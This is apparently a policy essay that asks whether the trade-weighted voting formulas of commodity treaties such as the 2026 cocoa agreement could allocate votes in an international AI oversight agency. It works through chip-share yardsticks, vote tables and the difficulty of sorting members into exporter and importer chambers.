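# Why semiconductors do not fit the voting rules of international commodity agreements

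## How commodity agreements share out votes, and how an AI chip is made

An international commodity agreement is a treaty through which governments that export or import a raw material try to stabilize or supervise trade in it. Governments have signed these treaties for coffee, cocoa, tin, sugar and grain. Most set up a council in which a government's votes depend on how much of the commodity it exports or imports, so Côte d'Ivoire, the largest cocoa exporter, has far more votes on cocoa than Gabon does.

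A similar rule could apply to artificial intelligence. Large AI models run on AI chips, which are processors built to train or run such models in data centres, and a handful of countries make nearly all of them. No international body has the power to set or supervise limits on advanced AI. If governments created such an AI agency, they would have to decide how many votes each member gets. An obvious option is to base votes on a country's share of the chips that the world makes, sells or owns. Whether that is a good basis depends on how the commodity rule works and how chips are made.

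### The cocoa formula

Cocoa has the newest treaty, UNCTAD's *International Cocoa Agreement, 2026* (2026). Governments settled its text in Geneva in February 2026, at a conference under the United Nations' trade and development body. In September the International Cocoa Council, where all member governments sit, decided to put the treaty fully into force from 1 October, according to Abidjan.net's *Cacao : l’Accord international de 2026 entre définitivement en vigueur le 1er octobre* (2026). The Cocoa Council used a fallback clause that applies when the ordinary conditions for entry into force have not been met. The new treaty keeps the voting formula of the one it replaces, the Council of the European Union's *International Cocoa Agreement, 2010, as amended, 2022* (2026).

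Members form two groups, exporters and importers, and each group holds 1,000 votes. A member's group normally depends on whether it exports or imports more cocoa, but a cocoa grower that imports more than it exports can, on certain conditions, choose to join the exporters. Brazil and Malaysia are both in the exporters' group, although the treaty's own trade figures list them among the importing countries.

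Each exporter starts with five basic votes. The remaining votes go out in proportion to trade, measured as average net exports over the latest three cocoa years with published figures (a cocoa year runs from October to September). As a formula:

votes of an exporter = 5 + (1,000 − 5*n*) × (*x* / *X*)

Here *n* is the number of exporting members, *x* is the country's average net exports and *X* is the total for all exporting members. No country may hold more than 400 votes, and any votes above that go to the others.

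Côte d'Ivoire's vote allocation illustrates how these rules combine. With 23 exporting members, the number in October 2025, basic votes use up 115 and leave 885. Côte d'Ivoire exported an average of about 1.98 million tonnes a year between 2021/22 and 2023/24, some 47 per cent of all exporting members' shipments. That gives it about 413 proportional votes, and its five basic votes bring the total to 418. The cap reduces this to 400, and the other 22 exporters share the surplus.

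The importers' formula differs in small ways. There are no basic votes but there is a minimum of five, and the trade figure combines net imports of beans with gross imports of cocoa products. The larger difference is that the European Union votes as one member and is exempt from the cap. The votes at 1 October 2025, as UNCTAD lists them, came out like this:

| Exporting members | Votes | Importing members | Votes |
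|---|---|---|---|
| Côte d'Ivoire | 400 | European Union | 947 |
| Ghana | 169 | Russia | 34 |
| Ecuador | 95 | Switzerland | 19 |
| Nigeria | 75 | | |
| Cameroon | 64 | | |
| 18 others | 197 | | |
| Total | 1,000 | Total | 1,000 |

The United States does not appear, though it is the largest importer after the EU. Such a formula can divide votes only among the governments that join.

Vote allocations change slowly. Ghana had 202 votes in October 2021 and 169 four years later, while Ecuador went from 79 to 95. Three-year averages reduce the effect of a bad harvest, so no government suddenly loses half its votes. If there are problems with the statistics, the Council may choose a different statistical basis. A new member also pays into the organisation's reserve fund, and the amount depends on the number of votes it will hold.

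### What it takes to win a vote

A distributed majority requires separate majorities in the Council's two chambers, exporters and importers, so neither group can outvote the other, however many members it has. Under the previous treaty, the Council needed a simple distributed majority, more than half of the votes cast in each chamber, to find that a member had broken its obligations. It could then suspend that member's voting rights.

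Contested Council decisions in general have a higher voting threshold. The Council first tries to reach a consensus. If it cannot reach one, a proposal needs two thirds of the votes cast in each chamber, with at least five exporting members and a majority of the importing members present. If three or fewer members on one side block the proposal, the Council votes again within 48 hours, and the proposal is rejected if it fails again.

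Under these rules, the balance looks less even than the equal totals of 1,000 votes suggest. If every exporter votes, a two-thirds majority takes 667 votes, and the exporters other than Côte d'Ivoire have only 600. Côte d'Ivoire can therefore block any contested decision by itself, even though the 400-vote cap keeps it well short of a majority. On the importing side, the EU can carry or block a vote alone, so the other two members' votes cannot change the result. The formula already tolerates a very large member on each side, so the dominance of a few countries in chips is not enough reason to call it unworkable for them.

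The treaty is now easier to amend. Half the members in each chamber must accept an amendment, and those members must hold half of that chamber's votes. The previous text required three quarters of the members and 85 per cent of the votes.

### What the votes were for

Votes mattered more in older commodity councils than in today's because they could change a country's export earnings. Some councils ran a buffer stock, a store of the commodity whose manager bought when the price fell and sold when it rose. Some set export quotas, which limited how much each exporting member could sell abroad.

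The 2001 cocoa agreement dropped the production quotas, buffer stock rules and other price controls of its five predecessors, as Just Food's *world international cocoa agreement enters into force* reported. Governments founded the Common Fund for Commodities in 1980, partly to finance buffer stocks. The fund lost that function on 10 January 2026, when the amendments in the United Nations' *Agreement Establishing the Common Fund for Commodities* (2026) took effect. Governments had adopted those amendments in 2014.

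The cocoa agreement still uses its voting formula, but the Council no longer has the powers the formula once governed. It now approves budgets and work programmes, appoints an executive director, collects statistics and discusses farmers' incomes. Its decisions bind the members, but few harm their interests. The current treaty therefore shows only that trade-weighted voting works for matters like these. An agency with authority to stop a government or a company from training an AI model would be more like the old quota councils.

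Most international organisations gave each state one vote, but commodity bodies adopted weighted votes. Zamora (1980), in *Voting in International Economic Organizations*, examined the four oldest and most active commodity schemes and noted that the others had closely similar voting structures. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), whose history appears to follow Zamora's, gives two reasons for the weighting: the bodies had narrow functions, and exports and imports gave them an easily defined yardstick. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls this a rough note and says that much of it came from conversations with language models, so it is a guide to the argument rather than an authority on the history. But its explanation fits the cocoa text well, because a cocoa council does one thing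 and published trade statistics nearly settle how large an interest each member has in it.

Forethought also reports Zamora's observation that organisations with weighted votes operated with the highest degree of consensus, partly because their functions were well defined and did not threaten individual members. This suggests that the formula helped members agree partly because little that was vital to any of them was at stake.

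### One chip, from drawing to data centre

Nvidia, an American company, sells most of the world's AI chips. Its engineers lay out each chip's circuit with specialised design software, most of it from the American firms Synopsys and Cadence and from Germany's Siemens. Nvidia has no chip factories, so it sends the finished design files to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. For the most advanced AI chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC, in Taiwan.

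TSMC begins with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, often from a Japanese supplier. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, often Japanese too, and prints the circuit onto it by lithography. For the finest patterns, TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, in which a laser strikes droplets of molten tin, the tin gives off EUV light, and mirrors project the pattern onto the wafer. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds EUV machines. The mirrors and lasers come from Germany, and ASML develops the light source in California.

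Printing is one step in a repeated cycle. After each exposure, other machines, many of them American or Japanese, etch material away or lay down a new film, and the wafer goes back for its next layer. The whole process takes months. The finished wafer carries dozens of large processors, not all of which work.

Even a working processor is of little use for AI without high-bandwidth memory, because it calculates much faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. High-bandwidth memory consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and wired together vertically. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, make most of it, and Micron, an American company, makes most of the rest. TSMC or a specialist contractor then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a common base, a step called advanced packaging. Packaging used to be cheap and get little attention, but for AI chips it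 is difficult enough to limit how many Nvidia can sell.

The packaged chip then goes to an electronics manufacturer, typically a Taiwanese firm with plants in Taiwan, Mexico or the United States, which builds it into a server. A cloud company, an AI developer or a government buys the server and installs it in a data centre, perhaps in a country that had no part in the earlier steps. The chip does not add to anyone's compute, the calculating capacity of installed AI chips, until this last step.

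China has a second chain, less complete. Huawei designs AI chips there and the foundry SMIC manufactures them, without EUV machines.

Cocoa has a simpler supply chain than chips. A farmer in Ghana grows the beans, a ship takes them to Amsterdam and a factory grinds them. For a chip, customs officers could record exports of a lithography machine, a memory stack, a packaged processor and a finished server from four countries, all necessary for the same few square centimetres of silicon. The design, which accounts for much of the price, may cross the border as a file that no customs officer sees.

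### What an AI agency might vote on, and who has proposed weighted votes

An agency that limits advanced AI would have to decide a few hard questions, such as how large a training run may be before it needs permission, whether to permit a particular run, and whether inspectors may enter a particular data centre. It would also have to decide whether a member has broken the rules and what follows if it has. The cocoa council is a fair model only for the agency's housekeeping, which would include setting the budget and choosing a director.

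The most detailed weighted voting scheme so far is in a separate note by Forethought. It goes beyond supervision and describes an international project to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially every economically useful task that people can, more cheaply. Members would agree not to train a model with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps) without the organisation's approval and oversight, and the organisation could change that threshold.

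Governments would have votes in proportion to their ownership of the project. The United States would own 52 per cent and the other founding members 15 per cent between them. A further 10 per cent would go to all countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, though only countries could vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. These include releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), deploying a model, and settling the basic aims that developers train into it.

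Chips do figure in this plan, but in the choice of members. The founders are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus four countries that Forethought regards as essential to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The plan leaves out Taiwan, where TSMC makes the processors, to improve the chance that China will join, though Taiwan could apply later. A voting formula based on chip output would instead put Taiwan near the top. The author presents the plan as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The choice of voting rule is still telling, because the author set out to be concrete and had the chip supply chain in mind, yet based votes on money rather than chip output.

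Money has long been a common basis for votes. The editor's note to Gold's *Developments in the Law and Institutions of International Economic Relations* describes monetary, financial and commodity bodies as weighting votes largely by each country's stake in the relevant assets. For technology, the nearest precedent is Intelsat, the satellite communications organisation founded in 1964 and the model for Forethought's plan. According to Forethought's overview, Intelsat weighted votes first by telephone traffic and later by each member's use of the satellites, with the United States limited to 40 per cent regardless of use. A compute-weighted vote could start from the same rule, with use of AI chips in place of satellite use.

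Some existing designs weight votes by equity, and some treaty drafts give each member one vote. But no published proposal appears to turn trade in chips into votes as completely as the cocoa treaty does for cocoa, with rules that let a clerk calculate the result from trade tables. A drafter would have to build such rules from the commodity model.

Forethought suspects that governments may accept weighted votes only in lending institutions, or where members contribute a great deal of money. A joint project to build AI would probably involve such contributions, but an agency that only supervises would not. Its smaller members might ask why owning more chips should give a government more say over limits on their use.

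### What the cocoa rule takes for granted

The cocoa formula relies on four conditions that its drafters hardly needed to state.

One assumption behind the voting rules is that the good is uniform and measurable. Cocoa is traded as beans, butter, paste or powder, and the cocoa treaty converts them all to beans when counting votes: a tonne of butter counts as 1.33 tonnes of beans, a tonne of paste as 1.25 and a tonne of powder as 1.18. The treaty also defines fine flavour cocoa and has an annex on it, but quality doesn't affect the count, so a tonne of fine flavour cocoa earns as many votes as a tonne of ordinary cocoa.

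The members must also fall into two separable camps. Equal chambers make sense when one side mainly sells and the other mainly buys, because the two sides then disagree about price in a predictable way and each needs protection from the other. The treaty can handle a few awkward cases such as Brazil and Malaysia. Zamora set aside cartels such as OPEC, the oil exporters' group, because they have only producers as members and so have no second camp to balance.

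Cocoa suppliers are also replaceable. In 2023/24 Ivorian exports fell by about 22 per cent from the year before, and Ghana's fell too. World exports fell by only about 6 per cent, because Nigeria and Cameroon each sold roughly 100,000 tonnes more and several smaller exporters also raised their sales. Buyers paid high prices that year, but they got most of their cocoa. Trade share is a reasonable measure of a supplier's power when losing that supplier reduces the market's supply by roughly that share or less. It is a poor measure for a company like ASML, because no other supplier could make up for the loss of its output.

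The last condition is a shared interest in steady trade. Exporters and importers of cocoa argue over price, but both want the trade to continue. The treaty commits them to work for fewer trade barriers and to encourage people to eat more chocolate. An AI agency would exist to impose limits, and some of its most powerful members already try to keep the best chips from other members.

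## Choosing what to count as a country's share of chips

Coffee traders count in standard 60-kilogram bags of green coffee. Although arabica usually costs more than robusta, a council that adds up bags gets a fair idea of each country's share of the trade. Chips have no such unit; the same weight of silicon could be a few hundred washing machine controllers or one AI processor that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

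Leaving out the chips in washing machines only partly helps, because AI chips also differ in computing power. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, reports that China received about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips between 2022 and June 2026 but less than 10 per cent of their total computing power, citing estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI.

Measuring chips by price is no better. AI chips, together with their memory and networking parts, brought in nearly a third of all semiconductor revenue in 2025, according to the market research firm Gartner (2026). If votes followed revenue, a country could get most of its influence over AI from selling chips for phones and cars. The price of an AI chip also includes the seller's profit, which rises in a shortage even though the chip's computing power stays the same.

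### Four candidate yardsticks

Sales by company headquarters are the easiest figures to find. In *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*, LaRocca (2026) reports that companies based in the United States sold $425 billion of semiconductors in 2025. That was 53.4 per cent of the world total and their highest share since 1984. LaRocca is research director at the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies. Gartner puts the combined share of South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix at 16.7 per cent.

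Taiwan looks small by this measure. MediaTek, which sells chips under its own name, has 2.3 per cent. TSMC does not count, because rankings of chip sales normally leave out foundries, whose output already appears in the sales of the companies that ordered it. The chips TSMC makes for Nvidia therefore count towards the share of the United States.

A treaty would also have to say which country a sale belongs to. Industry statistics can divide the same revenue by the buyer's region. According to the news site AIgazine, buyers in the Americas accounted for about $255 billion in 2025, or 32 per cent, and buyers in China for $213 billion, or 27 per cent. Companies can also move their headquarters between countries. Broadcom, now one of the largest American chip companies, was legally a Singapore company until 2018.

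Advanced fabrication capacity by location is closer to what an AI agency would care about, but the figures are poor. ICAEW, a British accountancy institute, gives Taiwan 92 per cent of the most advanced capacity and South Korea the other 8 per cent. This matches an industry estimate for 2019, and TSMC has since begun to make advanced chips in Arizona. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, so Taiwan surely still leads, but its margin is less clear.

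A country's share of advanced capacity depends on what "advanced" means. SMIC in China has none if the word means capacity that uses EUV machines, but some if it means the 7-nanometre generation of chips or newer. If capacity of every kind counts, the order of countries changes completely. SEMI, the trade association of chip equipment makers, counted $135 billion of spending on chipmaking equipment in 2025, of which China accounted for $49.3 billion, Taiwan for $31.5 billion, South Korea for $25.8 billion and North America for $10.9 billion. China's 37 per cent share covers new capacity of every kind, much of it for older types of chip.

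Customs exports of integrated circuits are the measure most like the cocoa figures. World Trade Atlas, a site built on a database that reconciles exporters' and importers' customs returns, puts Taiwan first in 2024 with 23.9 per cent, followed by China with 17.6 and South Korea with 17.2. The 23.9 per cent is the figure for "Other Asia", the heading under which the database places Taiwan.

The last candidate is installed AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines customs records with estimates of domestic production and finds that 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States. About 10 per cent ended up in China, including the chips China makes itself.

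| Yardstick | Period | Published shares | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales by company headquarters | 2025 | United States 53.4%, South Korea at least 16.7% | LaRocca; Gartner |
| Advanced fabrication capacity by location | about 2019 | Taiwan 92%, South Korea 8% | ICAEW |
| Customs exports of integrated circuits | 2024 | Taiwan 23.9%, China 17.6%, South Korea 17.2% | World Trade Atlas |
| AI compute by location | 2022 to mid-2026 | United States 72%, China about 10% | Epoch AI |

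### The same eight members under each yardstick

Suppose an AI agency has eight members: the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the European Union, Malaysia and Singapore. It uses the cocoa formula, but to keep the example simple, all eight vote in one chamber with 1,000 votes. Each member gets 5 basic votes, and the agency divides the other 960 in proportion to members' shares of chips, so each member has 5 + 960 × its share.

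A member with a 60 per cent share would have 581 votes. A cap of 400 removes 181 of them, and the other members divide these in proportion to their own shares. If the second-largest member has 20 per cent, it starts with 197 votes, receives half of the 181 and ends with about 288. The cap therefore gives the second-largest member far more extra votes than it gives each small member.

The table applies this rule to the published shares. It is an illustration, not a forecast, because no source gives all eight shares for every yardstick. Members without a published figure split the remainder equally, and an asterisk marks their votes. Numbers in brackets are votes before the cap and redistribution, where these change the result.

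| Member | Sales by headquarters | Advanced fabrication | Customs exports | AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 400 (518) | 33 (5) | 84* | 400 (696) |
| China | 65* (53) | 33 (5) | 174 | 207 (101) |
| Taiwan | 65* (53) | 400 (888) | 234 | 66* (34) |
| South Korea | 207 (165) | 400 (82) | 170 | 66* (34) |
| Japan, EU, Malaysia and Singapore, each | 65* (53) | 33 (5) | 84* | 66* (34) |

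*Rounding keeps some columns from adding up to exactly 1,000.*

The United States has between 33 and 400 votes depending on the measure, so the choice of measure matters more to it than anything else in the formula. If contested decisions need two thirds of the votes, as they do in the cocoa council, a member with 334 can block one alone. Counting by headquarters or by compute gives the United States that power, counting advanced fabrication gives it to each of Taiwan and South Korea, and counting exports gives it to no country.

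The redistribution rule also fails in the fabrication column. Taiwan's surplus of 488 votes must be divided among the other members in proportion to their shares, but only South Korea has a share. It would rise to 570 votes, which is also over the cap. That leaves 170 votes for six members whose shares are all zero, and a proportional rule cannot divide them. The table splits them equally, which gives Malaysia as many votes as the United States. The drafters of the cocoa agreement did not face this problem, because every cocoa exporter has a share above zero.

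A member reaches the cap at a share of about 41 per cent. Above that, its exact share no longer affects its own votes, so the United States gets 400 votes whether it has 60 or 78 per cent of the world's AI compute. For the other members, precision matters more than it would without the cap, because the surplus votes are distributed in proportion to their shares, which magnifies any error in them. In the compute column, redistribution alone doubles China's votes.

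### Why customs figures mislead

A government negotiating this treaty might well prefer to use customs data on exports, since they are official, annual and available for nearly every country. They also produce the most even spread of votes, but much of that evenness comes from how customs officers record chips.

Customs codes have no category for AI chips. Processors come under a general heading for integrated circuits. A processor mounted on an accelerator board or built into a server comes under headings that also cover ordinary computers and their parts, as Tom's Hardware explains in an account of Taiwan's shipments to Malaysia. A count of integrated circuits therefore includes chips made for toasters but misses AI processors that leave Taiwan inside servers.

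The distortion can be large on the import side. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), a compilation by the trade-data site OEC, lists Hong Kong as the largest importer of processors in 2023, with 20.2 per cent of the world total. Singapore had 8.9 per cent and the United States 4.9 per cent. Yet the United States received about 60 per cent of the world's new AI computing power that year, according to estimates relayed by Banyan Hill.

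Hong Kong and Singapore rank so high partly because they are trading hubs, and chips that companies import and send on can be counted again as exports. Hong Kong has no advanced chip factories, but it has 11 per cent of the world's exports of AI-related goods, almost as much as Taiwan's 12, according to a study by the credit insurer Allianz Trade covered in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. The cocoa treaty limits this problem by using net exports, which subtract imports. The integrated-circuit shares in World Trade Atlas include re-exports, and even net figures would work poorly when chips arrive as parts and leave inside computers.

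Importing and exporting countries sometimes record different values for the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Whoever calculates the votes would have to choose between the two governments' figures. Company accounts might not help, because Nvidia reports revenue by the customer's billing location, which Notebookcheck notes does not show where the goods physically go.

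A chip's origin is harder to assign than that of a cocoa bean, which comes from the country where it grew. A processor designed in California, fabricated in Taiwan and packaged in Malaysia has three plausible origins. Customs authorities often choose the last place where work substantially changed the product, and packaging can count as such work.

In April 2025, for example, during China's tariff fight with the United States, the China Semiconductor Industry Association told companies to declare a chip's origin as the place where its wafer was fabricated, whether or not the chip had been packaged, news agencies reported. The association based its notice on Chinese customs rules. Processors that American companies ordered from TSMC therefore counted as Taiwanese and escaped China's tariffs on American goods, while chips that Intel or Texas Instruments fabricated in the United States were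 subject to them.

The fabrication site is also a sensible choice for a voting rule, because fabrication is so hard to relocate. But a treaty that relied on national customs data would depend on origin rules that a government can adopt for tariff reasons and that other governments needn't follow. For example, a processor that TSMC makes in Arizona and sends to Taiwan for packaging is American under the rule in the Chinese notice but Taiwanese under a rule based on packaging. The treaty would need its own definition, and each member's negotiators could work out beforehand how many votes each definition would give them.

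### Whether value-added statistics repair the measure

Economists' standard way to avoid double counting is to use value-added trade statistics, which credit each country only with the value it adds to a product, however many borders the product crosses. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes such statistics based on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other.

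An example with invented numbers shows how much this would change. South Korea sells $15 of memory to Taiwan. A Taiwanese foundry adds $15 of fabrication and packaging, and Taiwan exports the finished processor to Mexico for $100, of which $70 goes to the American company that designed it. A factory in Mexico adds $30 of parts and work and exports a $130 server to the United States.

| Country | Recorded exports | Share | Value added | Share |
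|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | $15 | 6% | $15 | 12% |
| Taiwan | $100 | 41% | $15 | 12% |
| Mexico | $130 | 53% | $30 | 23% |
| United States | $0 | 0% | $70 | 54% |
| Total | $245 | | $130 | |

Customs officers have recorded $245 of exports for a $130 server. Counting value added instead removes this double counting, as well as the advantage of a hub that only passes goods along. It also credits the designer's country.

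It works much less well as a basis for allocating votes. The OECD's tables put chips in one broad industry with computers, electronics and optical instruments, and they appear several years late. Finer estimates are possible, and Epoch AI has traced chips through input-output tables to compare how exposed China and the United States are to a supply shock. But a statistician making such estimates has to assume how a whole industry's imports divide among its products, and a government that lost votes because of that assumption would contest it.

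The larger problem is that value added includes profit. In the example, most of the American share is what Nvidia's customers pay above the cost of manufacture. If the price of the processor doubled and nothing else changed, the United States would gain votes even though no one was doing more computing. Multinational companies can also record profits from designs in low-tax countries, which might move votes there too. Value-added figures would make a trade-based formula similar to counting sales by company headquarters, with better accounting, but they would not measure computing power.

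### Whether counting chips by performance does better

Counting AI chips by performance directly measures what an AI agency would supervise, and a unit for it already exists. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* expresses computing capacity in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. The method divides the maximum number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's maximum, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. One Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The cocoa treaty similarly converts cocoa butter into an equivalent amount of beans.

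The worth of a chip, however, depends on what it is used for, whereas butter takes roughly the same quantity of beans whatever the buyer does with it. Peak operations leave out memory and the speed of connections between chips, which matter a great deal when a company runs a finished model for its users. Epoch AI has therefore built a second index for agentic inference, which means running models that carry out tasks in many steps. According to its *AI chips*, the world's capacity for such work grew 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for 8-bit compute.

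The two indices would distribute votes differently. In mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell generation had half of the world's peak compute but about 73 per cent of its capacity for agentic inference, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). A country with many Blackwell chips would gain votes under the newer index, and a country that relied on older or domestically made chips would probably lose them. The newer index is not obviously more accurate. In a check on one Chinese model, Kimi K3, Blackwell-generation hardware reached about half the throughput that the index predicted.

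Negotiators could agree on a unit, as they did for cocoa butter. Deciding which country the compute belongs to would be harder. A chip in a Malaysian data centre may belong to an American cloud company and run models for a Chinese developer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of large computing clusters, warns that a cluster's location does not necessarily determine who uses it. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in the ChinaTalk newsletter, estimates that about a fifth of the AI compute available to China in November 2026 was rented abroad.

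China's share shows how much these choices can change the result. The last column gives the votes each figure would produce among eight members, before any cap.

| What the figure counts | China's share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Compute owned by Chinese companies, end of 2025, without smuggled chips | just over 5% | about 53 |
| Compute that ended up in China, 2022 to mid-2026 | about 10% | 101 |
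| Ownership data again, in gigawatts of power | about 11% | 111 |
| Performance of known computing clusters in China, May 2025 | 15% | 149 |
| AI chips received, counted singly, 2022 to mid-2026 | about 18% | 178 |

The ownership figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a projection of Europe's position, uses the same ownership database but measures share by electrical power. That roughly doubles China's share, presumably because China's chips do less computation per watt. The cluster figure is also Epoch AI's, so most of this range comes from one organisation measuring share in several reasonable ways.

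The cap widens the range. The cluster figures give the United States 75 per cent of compute and China 15 per cent. The United States is cut to 400 votes, and China receives three fifths of the votes above the cap, which brings it to 344, enough to block a two-thirds decision alone. The figures for where chips ended up give the two countries 72 and 10 per cent, which leaves China with 207 votes, too few to block a decision alone. Both sets of figures describe compute by location, and the choice between them, which few ministers would notice, could decide whether China has a veto.

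Neither spreadsheet is complete. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) uses the cluster data to say that the United States "controls" about 75 per cent of global AI compute, although the data give the location of clusters. It counts 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7 as of October 2025. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million. The dates may not match exactly, but the known clusters evidently hold only a small part of the world's AI chips, and the rest may be distributed differently.

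Data on chip sales cover much more but have different gaps. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* follows five large designers and leaves out smaller ones, and some of the chips it counts as delivered may not yet be running. The gaps are wide for China. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025, and its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents by two separate methods but expresses confidence in that number only to within an order of magnitude, a margin of error that would be unacceptable in a table of cocoa figures.

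Copying the cocoa agreement's three-year average would do little to steady the figures. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the latest year accounts for 64 per cent of the three-year total, so a single year's purchases would largely decide the votes. Averaging each country's yearly percentages would avoid this. The drafters would also have to decide whether to count purchases or the chips still in use. Cocoa's drafters could ignore the difference because people eat the crop. Chips work for years, so a count of installed computing power needs a rule for when to remove a chip.

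A supporter of performance counting can reasonably answer that these are outsiders' estimates and that an agency would have better information. An agency that limits training runs would need to know where the large clusters are anyway, and its inspectors could check what members declare. Governments have also tried to ration compute by country. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) recounts that in January 2025 the United States issued a framework that capped exports of compute to most of the world, and later rescinded it. But Washington could count the exports it licensed, while the agency would have to count everyone's chips, including those obtained illegally. A member would have to admit having those chips to claim votes for them.

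Inspection would in any case come too late for the first allocation of votes. Members need votes before they can appoint a director or approve a budget for inspectors, so the agency would have to start with estimates like these or with a table that governments negotiate. Of the four yardsticks, installed compute still fits the agency's work best. A treaty that uses it should set out the unit, the rule for attributing chips to countries and the opening figures, because these cannot be taken from trade statistics.

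## Deciding who is a producer, who is a consumer and who can join

In the eight-member example, every government voted in one chamber. A treaty on the cocoa model would first have to settle which governments can join, then sort them into exporters and importers.

### What the two chambers protect

A distributed majority lets importers block, for example, an export quota that would raise the price too far. In a single chamber dominated by exporters, importers could only leave the treaty or buy from countries outside it.

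This works only if governments vote with the side they sit on. If one member of the importers' chamber holds 400 of its 1,000 votes but earns more from selling than it spends on buying, it may side with the exporters. They would then need only 101 of the other 600 votes to reach a simple majority of 501. The genuine importers could oppose a quota by nearly five to one and still lose. Giving the mixed country votes in both chambers would be no better, because it could then vote for the same proposal in both.

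### How much of the trade runs both ways

Economists have a simple index for how far a country both sells and buys the same product:

two-way trade = 1 − |exports − imports| / (exports + imports)

It is 0 when trade runs in only one direction and 1 when exports and imports are equal. Exports of 100 and imports of 400 give 1 − 300/500, or 0.4.

Brazil's index for coffee is close to 0. It exported 40.0 million bags in 2025, according to the trade site Qahwa World, and imports very little. Even a million bags of imports would give an index of only 0.05. Germany grows no coffee, but its index is 0.84 because it exported $2.97 billion of coffee in 2023 and imported $4.06 billion, according to OEC.

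The chip figures below come from 2024 customs returns under the general heading for integrated circuits. They have all the faults of customs data, but a treaty modelled on the cocoa agreement would use the same figures.

| Product and country | Exports | Imports | Index | Chamber by net trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee: Brazil, 2025 | 40.0m bags | very small | under 0.05 | Exporters |
| Coffee: Germany, 2023 | $2.97bn | $4.06bn | 0.84 | Importers |
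| Chips: Taiwan, 2024 | $165bn | $94bn | 0.73 | Exporters |
| Chips: South Korea, 2024 | $120bn | $61bn | 0.67 | Exporters |
| Chips: Malaysia, 2024 | $77bn | $54bn | 0.83 | Exporters |
| Chips: United States, 2024 | $51bn | $40bn | 0.89 | Exporters |
| Chips: Japan, 2024 | $32bn | $23bn | 0.84 | Exporters |
| Chips: China, 2024 | $160bn | $387bn | 0.59 | Importers |
| Chips: Netherlands, 2024 | $3.0bn | $4.6bn | 0.80 | Importers |

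Germany scores as high on coffee as Japan does on chips, and other European countries also re-export much of the coffee they import. An older study by the International Coffee Organization found that Belgium re-exported 63.9 per cent of its green (unroasted) coffee imports, Switzerland 37.2 per cent and Germany 30.5 per cent. *The German market potential for coffee*, a guide from CBI, a Dutch agency that helps exporters in developing countries, puts Germany's direct re-exports at about a fifth.

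The index also depends on whether trade is measured by weight or by value. Germany imported about 1.16 million tonnes of green coffee in 2024, according to the Coffee Board of India's *CoffeeReport Germany*, and exported 473,000 tonnes of coffee, according to Qahwa World's *Germany Earns More From Coffee Than Producing African Nations* (2025). The two sources count slightly different products, but their figures give an index of about 0.58 by weight, well below the index by value. German companies import raw beans and sell much of the coffee roasted and branded, at a higher price per tonne.

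The coffee council does not have this problem. However much coffee Germany resells, its roasters want beans to be cheap and plentiful, so it has an importer's interests. The council also does not have to classify Germany, because the European Union is a single importing member. The EU accounted for 78 per cent of importing members' imports from 2021 to 2024, according to International Coffee Organization figures.

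A high index therefore does not prove that two chambers will fail. For coffee, whether a country grows the crop settles nearly every doubtful case. Chips have no equivalent test, because their production is spread across half a dozen countries. Much of the two-way trade in chips is between steps of production, as when Taiwan imports memory and exports it again alongside a processor. The mixing of imports and exports is also increasing. Taiwan's index, calculated from customs figures in the U.S. Commerce Department's *Taiwan Country Commercial Guide*, rose from 0.61 in 2023 to 0.73 in 2024 and 0.78 in the first half of 2025.

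### Seven governments that do not fit

Suppose the drafters ignore all this and sort the seven chip economies by net trade. The cocoa formula then gives these votes in the exporters' chamber:

| Exporting member | Net exports, 2024 | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | $70.6bn | 400 |
| South Korea | $59.7bn | 346 |
| Malaysia | $22.5bn | 133 |
| United States | $10.3bn | 64 |
| Japan | $9.2bn | 57 |

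China and the Netherlands would be the only importers, with about 993 votes for China and 7 for the Netherlands. A cap of 400 votes per member could not correct this, because the two could then hold at most 800 of the 1,000 votes they must share.

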